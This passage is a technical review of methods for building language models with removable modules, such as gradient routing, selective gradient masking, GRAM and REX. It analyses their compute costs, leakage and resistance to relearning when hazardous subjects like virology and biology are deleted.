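from points inside a circle where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign. They then tested the networks on points where the signs differ. In the modular network, each input first passed through its own module. Its loss on the new points was nearly the same as on the training region, while a fully connected network and one with a narrow but mixed early stage did much worse.

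The training points cover positive and negative values of both inputs, and only the combinations are new. A module that has learned how the output depends on $x_1$ can therefore apply that knowledge at any value of $x_2$. The modules learned the right components, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, up to scaling and a constant. The result also held for randomly chosen wave functions with the same structure.

However, in about two or three of 20 runs, the modular network found a different function that fits the training region equally well but fails outside it. The average losses for this task leave out the five highest and five lowest runs, so they do not reflect these failures. All the functions in these tests also matched the structure built into the modular network.

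With the penalty, an experimenter does not in principle need to know the division beforehand, but the data required grows exponentially with the number of independent parts. To learn that $x_2$ has no effect on the first output, a network has to compare examples that are close together in every input, and such examples become rarer as inputs are added. If one input requires $m$ examples, $D$ inputs require on the order of $Dm^D$. With $m = 10$, that is 40,000 examples for four inputs and 800 million for eight. A network with the correct division built in could learn all the functions from about $m$ examples, because each module only has to learn how one output depends on one input.

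## The cost of removable modules in language models

A network needs a lot of data to learn on its own which inputs belong in which module. The developers of a language model often know part of this division in advance, because they can label documents by subject. They can then use the labels to choose which weights to update on each document. This method doesn't require a penalty on weights, and the modules can stay connected to the rest of the network.

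Labels also allow a much stricter test of functional separation. Clusters trained only for high clusterability often failed to specialize. With labels, developers can choose which module learns a subject, delete that module, and check whether the model has lost the subject and little else. They can then train the model briefly on the deleted subject, and if the ability returns almost at once, the deletion only hid it.

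Removable modules are usually meant to control access to dangerous knowledge. A developer might want to offer a model's knowledge of virology to vetted laboratories but not to the public. Data filtering, which leaves virology documents out of training, can achieve this, but each combination of subjects requires another full training run. Filtered models are therefore the standard for judging a single model with removable modules.

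### Loss as training compute

Late in training, a tiny improvement in a language model's loss takes a lot of compute, so raw losses are hard to interpret. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, convert them into a compute ratio. They measure the loss of an ordinary model about 100 times during training and fit a curve $L(s)$ of loss against the training step $s$. The inverse of the curve, $L^{-1}$, gives the step at which the ordinary model reaches a given loss, so that

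$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the modular model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}$$

Suppose the ordinary model's loss after $s$ training steps is $10\,s^{-0.1}$, so that it ends at 3.98 after 10,000 steps. If a modular model of the same size ends at 4.00, the ordinary model reached that loss after 9,537 steps, and the compute ratio is 0.95. A 0.5% higher loss therefore corresponds to 5% less training.

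Each kind of text has its own ratio. When a good removable module is switched on, the ratio is near 1 on both general text and the module's subject. Deleting the module should lower the ratio on its subject and leave the other ratios unchanged.

### Choosing which weights learn from an example

The method began with gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. Training works backwards from the output to compute each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight changed. Gradient routing multiplies the signals passed back through the network by factors that depend on the example's label. A factor of 1 leaves a signal unchanged and a factor of 0 blocks it. The network computes its output as usual, but the example updates only some of the weights.

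Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty on the size of the numbers. They then trained a separate decoder on the half meant for 5 to 9. It produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half contained little information about them. This is a strong result because a network trained in the ordinary way on only one group of digits can encode the other with low error.

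Routing can also affect text that has no label. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the word "California" to one entry in the vector that the layers share. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same entry, although the researchers had not routed them. They call this absorption, and it matters because labels in a large collection of text are never complete.

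The early version could slow learning severely. It stopped signals at the neurons, which also altered the gradients reaching earlier layers. In a later comparison on Wikipedia, a model trained this way finished with roughly the same losses as a filtered model had reached 20% of the way through its own training.

### Masking gradients in a bilingual model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduce this disruption with selective gradient masking. They reserve one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer as the module. For text labelled as forget data, they calculate all gradients normally and set those outside the module to zero just before the weights change. The steps depend on the label:

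| Label | Calculating the output | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data | Whole network | Module only |
| Retain data | Module set to zero | Everything except the module |
| No label | Whole network | All |

Setting the module to zero on labelled retain data trains the rest of the network to work without it. After training, permanently setting the module's weights to zero deletes it.

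The first test used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the data to forget. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the model without its module was about as good at English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training. Both models were trained on the same English text, so missing data cannot explain the difference. Part of it may come from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, because both languages updated them. Deleting the module probably also removed some English ability, because three quarters of the English text was unlabeled and so trained the module too.

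In return, the method tolerates missing labels. In another run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabeled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, about 0.007, the leakage. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

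Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that separation improves with scale, but the largest model also trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest. If the same amount of Spanish had leaked in both, the leakage ratio would still have fallen to about an eighth of its value in the smallest model.

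Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage without a correction they use in their other experiments. The correction adjusts the unreasonably low probabilities that some words can get when a module is deleted, which make the loss higher than the model's knowledge would justify. Without it, leakage may appear smaller than it is.

### What biology teaches the rest of the model

The second experiment used English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget data. The model had 254 million parameters, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a model trained on data filtered to remove the biology articles, and with one trained under a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They report compute penalties, and a 5% penalty corresponds to a compute ratio of 0.95. Their reference curve comes from four ordinary models of different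 sizes instead of one model's progress during training, so the values are not strictly comparable with those of Roland and colleagues.

| Test articles | Selective masking, module deleted | Biology filtered out | Biology and related subjects filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.01 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| General knowledge | 0.94–0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

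Shilov and colleagues report a 5% penalty on general knowledge in their results but 6% in their introduction. Both numbers refer to the same chart, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Rounding a value near 5.5% differently in the two places could explain it. They also attribute the penalty to the computation that masking requires, but they calculate it from the final loss, so it measures how much less the model learned.

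Lost transfer could account for much of this penalty. The weights outside the module no longer learn anything from the biology articles. If those articles contained as much general knowledge as others, this would be equivalent to losing about 3.7% of the training. The estimate is rough, because the conversion from loss to compute may be off by several percentage points. For instance, the weaker filter replaced only 3.7% of the text with other articles but seems to gain 10%. Some of that gain could also come from capacity that the model no longer uses for biology.

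The filters score above 1 because they use the whole compute budget on other subjects. Selective masking loses about 14% of the compute on general knowledge when the baseline is the weaker filter instead of the ordinary model.

The penalty is much larger for subjects close to biology, at 38%. Articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology, so the module probably learns part of their content through absorption. This makes the removal more thorough but also takes away knowledge the developer may want to keep. The stricter filter removes even more of this knowledge, with a penalty of 67%.

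A module may also learn its own subject badly if the rest of the model cannot learn from the same data. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model had a compute ratio of only 0.15 on biology. All its knowledge from articles labelled as biology had to fit into one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Shilov and colleagues also tried a module with 256 neurons and let biology articles update the embeddings and the output weights of every MLP. The ratio on biology rose to 0.70, and general knowledge was 1% better than in the ordinary model. But after deletion, the ratio on biology was 0.12 instead of 0.01. This version had a larger module, fewer masks and more labelled retain data, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

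Fine-tuning on biology showed that the original version had removed the knowledge rather than hidden it. The model needed 350 steps to match the ordinary model at biology, while the two filtered models needed 325 and 350. A model treated with RMU, which disrupts knowledge in an already trained network, needed only 50.

### Small modules around a shared core

Roland and colleagues designed their modules to work well both when they are on and after someone deletes them. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), keeps a large MLP in every layer, the core, and adds a small MLP for each subject. The output of the layer is

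$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Attention and embeddings belong to the core parameters as well.

For a batch of text labelled as subject $i$, the core and module $i$ calculate the output together. The module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from it with a set probability, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). This probability controls how much the core can gain from the module's data.

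GRAM was tested on Simple Stories, a set of about 2 million generated children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, had their own modules, and the other 44 formed the core data. The models had about 26 million parameters. The core MLP had 1,856 neurons per layer and each module had 192, so the core and one module together matched the ordinary model's 2,048. The update probability was 0.3.

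The table gives compute ratios averaged over three runs and five versions of each model, one with all four topics removed and four that each keep a different topic. The last column shows how well the models did after brief fine-tuning on stories about the removed topics.

| Method | Core topics | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
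| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters trained after the core | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM scores so close to filtering that three runs are too few to establish a difference. Filtering scores below 1 on the core topics, so most of GRAM's loss there also appears in separate models trained without the removed stories. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to give uncertain answers on unwanted topics, mainly hides the model's knowledge of them. Fine-tuning returned the MaxEnt model almost to the ordinary model's level.

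The filtered models still reach 0.78 on topics left out of their training data. Stories on the other topics teach the same vocabulary, grammar and ways of telling a story, which make up most of what a small model learns. A module can remove only what is specific to its topic, so 0.78 is about as low as removal can go without harming the core. Adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished core, went down to 0.69, but their core ratio was only 0.84.

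### How often a module's data update the core

The most direct test of separation against transfer is a series of runs in which Roland and colleagues varied the update probability from 0 to 1. They did this on Simple Stories and kept the other settings fixed. These are the two ends of the range:

| Probability that a module's data update the core | Core topics | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
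|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

All four ratios rise with the probability. Complete isolation lowers the core ratio by 0.07 and the kept topic's ratio by 0.16. But when the core learns from all the text, deletion removes little, and fine-tuning restores almost everything. No setting in the range gives both the best performance and the best removal.

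The drop on the core topics is close to what we would expect from missing data. Four of 48 topics make up about 8% of the stories if the topics are equally common. If those stories contributed as much to core performance as any others, losing them would lower the core ratio by about 8%. The measured drop, from 0.97 to 0.90, is 7%.

Even at a probability of 1 the core ratio is 0.97, so some of the loss has another cause. One possible cause is that GRAM switches on a randomly chosen module for half the batches of core text, to prepare the core to work with any module on or off. Roland and colleagues varied this fraction too, with the update probability fixed at 0.3. Without any such batches, the core had a ratio of 0.98 when it ran alone, but only 0.87 when a module was on, because the modules had not been trained on core text and interfered with the core. When between 40% and 80% of the core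 batches included a module, both ratios were about 0.93. When every core batch included one, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio when it ran alone fell to 0.79.

A core that will always run alone therefore loses about 2% of its training compute at this update probability. One that has to work in every combination loses about 7%, so making the model switchable adds about five percentage points to the loss. The model also does worse on the kept topic, whose ratio fell from 1.05 to 0.92 as the fraction rose from 0 to 1.

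### Transfer in one direction

Making a module removable preserves transfer from the core to the module but prevents most transfer in the other direction. The module always works with the core, so it can build on everything the core has learned. The core has to work after someone deletes the module, so it cannot rely on the module's output and has to give up most of what the module's data would have taught it.

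This arrangement suits a small module next to a large core. In the earlier pooling example, if the small task could use the large task's estimate, it would keep the benefit of sharing when the tasks are identical, and the large task would lose very little by learning alone.

In the runs with an update probability of 0, the core never learned from the four topics, but its ratio on removed topics was already 0.69. With the topic's own module on, the ratio was 0.88. Most of the performance on a kept topic therefore came from training on general stories, and the module added what was specific to the topic.

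DEMix, an older design by Gururangan and colleagues, seems to show the effect of having no shared core MLP. It gives each domain its own MLP in every layer, all the same size, and runs one at a time. Its ratios of 0.25 on core topics and 0.18 on a kept topic are far below GRAM's. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the combination of having no shared core and unequal data, because each topic's MLP has to learn basic language from a small fraction of the stories.

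Unequal data could explain the 0.18, but not the core average of 0.25, because the core MLP trained on 44 of the 48 topics. The averaging may be the cause. Each sample story from DEMix was generated with only the core MLP or only one topic's MLP. If Roland and colleagues scored the model in the same way, four of the five versions behind the core average used an MLP that had never trained on core stories. The average would then be 0.25 if the core MLP were as good as the ordinary model and the other four versions scored about 0.06. This would also explain the odd result that DEMix did better on removed topics than on kept ones.

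The comparison therefore mixes the effects of at least three things: the missing core, the unequal data and possibly the choice of MLP during testing. Training DEMix on equally large domains and testing each domain with its own MLP would isolate the effect of the core. Until someone does this, the low scores are weak evidence of how much a shared core contributes.

One-way transfer also means that the drop in performance depends on how much data goes to the modules. In another set of runs on Simple Stories, Roland and colleagues gave 20% of the training text to modules and divided it among 4 to 20 topics. The core ratio stayed at about 0.88 however many topics there were, below the 0.94 of the main experiment, where the four topics had their natural share. The ratio on removed topics rose slightly with more modules, between 0.65 and 0.74, perhaps because each module had less text to learn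 from.

### Virology, code and missing labels

Dangerous or specialized subjects usually make up far less than 20% of a model's training text. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Another 160 million tokens, or 1%, covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and GRAM had a module of about 49 million parameters for each of these subjects. Here GRAM's core MLP was as large as the ordinary model's, so the modules added parameters. To keep the compute equal, they trained GRAM on slightly less text.

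With the virology module on, the ratio on virology was about 0.98, and the ratio on core text was about 1 whether the module was on or off. When Roland and colleagues scaled the module's output from zero to full strength, performance on virology improved steadily and performance on core text did not change. GRAM also kept its performance on virology when all four modules were on, although they had never been on together during training. Separately trained adapters generally got worse when combined. One GRAM model can therefore provide 16 combinations of the four subjects, whereas filtering would need 16 training runs.

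A repeat of the test used models with 400 million parameters and labelled only half the text. Filtering treats unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered model still learned the unwanted subjects and had a ratio of 0.85 on them. GRAM let unlabelled text update the core and all the modules, and its ratio on those subjects was 0.60 after deletion. The ratio on core text was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering, so GRAM's better removal was equivalent to losing about 3% of the compute.

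A filtered model with complete labels scored only 0.92 on core text in this comparison. Roland and colleagues suggest that the other models gained from transfer, since some text on the four subjects had updated their general weights. But the four subjects make up only 1% of the tokens, so transfer would have to be very strong to explain the seven-point gap. A difference in training procedure could also produce a gap of this size, as their runs at other scales show.

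### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, to see how the performance loss changes with scale. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, and the four subjects stayed at 1% of the core data. The researchers compared versions that kept only general knowledge and virology.

GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size. For both methods, the core ratio changed little as the models grew, while the ratio on the removed subjects fell. Roland and colleagues think that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model uses more of its training to learn facts that appear only in texts on the subject, and deletion removes those facts. General data therefore limits removal less as models grow.

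Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, partly because every model got the same amount of fine-tuning data. The 512 passages for each removed subject, about half a million tokens, were a much smaller share of the training data for a large model than for a small one.

The evidence is weaker for the largest models. Roland and colleagues trained three models at each size up to 800 million parameters but only one each at 2 billion and 5 billion, so it is unclear how much the results at those two sizes depend on chance. At 5 billion, GRAM's ratio on virology also jumped above the trend. They attribute this jump to a change in how they combined small batches of text into one update, not to the model's size.

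Each training update for the smaller GRAM and filtered models used text from a single category. The modules learned poorly this way, so the researchers compensated by training the models on three or four times as much text on the four subjects. At 5 billion parameters, they mixed categories within each update and kept each module's gradients separate. They still used the extra text, although it was no longer needed. A dotted line on their chart shows their guess at the correct value.

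A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. Without the extra text, switching to mixed updates raised GRAM's ratio on virology from 0.75 to 1.11 and its core ratio from 0.94 to 0.99, while the ratio on removed subjects stayed at about 0.7. Roland and colleagues think that gradients from core text had diluted the modules' updates. But the ordinary model, which has no modules, also had a virology ratio of only 0.76 with single-category updates, so it may simply be inefficient to concentrate a rare subject's text in occasional updates.

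The same check gives a cleaner estimate of how much GRAM reduces the core's performance. With single-category updates, the core ratio was 0.95 for the ordinary model and 0.94 for GRAM. With mixed updates, the ratios were 1.00 and 0.99. Both differences are equivalent to about 1% of the training compute, although each condition was run only once. Below 5 billion parameters, the reference model always used mixed updates while GRAM did not, so this mismatch accounts for part of GRAM's apparent performance loss in the scaling experiment.

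### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All these methods start from an untrained network, so they can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate knowledge that is already mixed together in a trained model. They work with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

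Jin and colleagues' method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer. Each is a copy of an existing expert that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. REX weakens the originals by scaling them down. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs without them and updates only the old ones. Two additional losses train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. Finally, REX deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the rest.

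They measured general performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many academic and professional subjects. The abstract reports that it changes by less than 3 points for Qwen3.5 when the biology experts are deleted. This compares the model before and after deletion, both of which REX has already altered. The loss from the original model is 5.2 points:

| Model | Knowledge removed | Original MMLU | After REX, new experts present | New experts deleted | Total loss |
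|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Biology | 82.4% | 80.1% | 77.2% | 5.2 |
| Intern-S2 | Biology | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Biology | 74.3% | 72.6% | 68.7% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | Cybersecurity | 82.4% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 1.7 |
| Intern-S2 | Cybersecurity | 85.0% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 0.9 |
| Gemma 4 | Cybersecurity | 74.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 2.4 |

Much of the loss in performance happens before the deletion. When Jin and colleagues removed biology knowledge from Intern-S2, its MMLU score fell from 85.0% to 83.2% while REX moved the knowledge, to 82.3% when they deleted the experts, and to 81.0% after the final RMU step.

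As in the Wikipedia model, neighbouring subjects lost the most. The ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but account for 57 to 75% of the drop in score when REX removes biology. Other abilities can also decline. Removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 71.4% to 53.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning later raised it to 69.9%, compared with 72.2% for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

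Deletion also removes less knowledge than it does in a model built with modules from the start. When Jin and colleagues deleted the experts from Qwen3.5, its score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology where guessing gives 25%, fell from 83.2% to 62.9%. It fell to 32.4% only with the RMU step. Attention and some other shared parts stay frozen while REX moves the knowledge, so any knowledge they contain remains after deletion.

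RMU applied directly to the original Qwen3.5 gave 41.6% on WMDP-Bio and 81.8% on MMLU. Before any further training, REX scores 9.2 points lower than RMU on hazardous knowledge (WMDP-Bio), but also 4.6 points lower on general performance (MMLU). Its main benefit appears after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of unrelated instructions, when the RMU model returned to 78.8% on WMDP-Bio and the REX model reached only 42.8%.

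The 42.8% result requires the developer to fine-tune the model with the new experts attached, so that they absorb most of what the model relearns, and then delete them. Someone who downloads the public model does not have these experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model without them, it reached 63.0% on WMDP-Bio.
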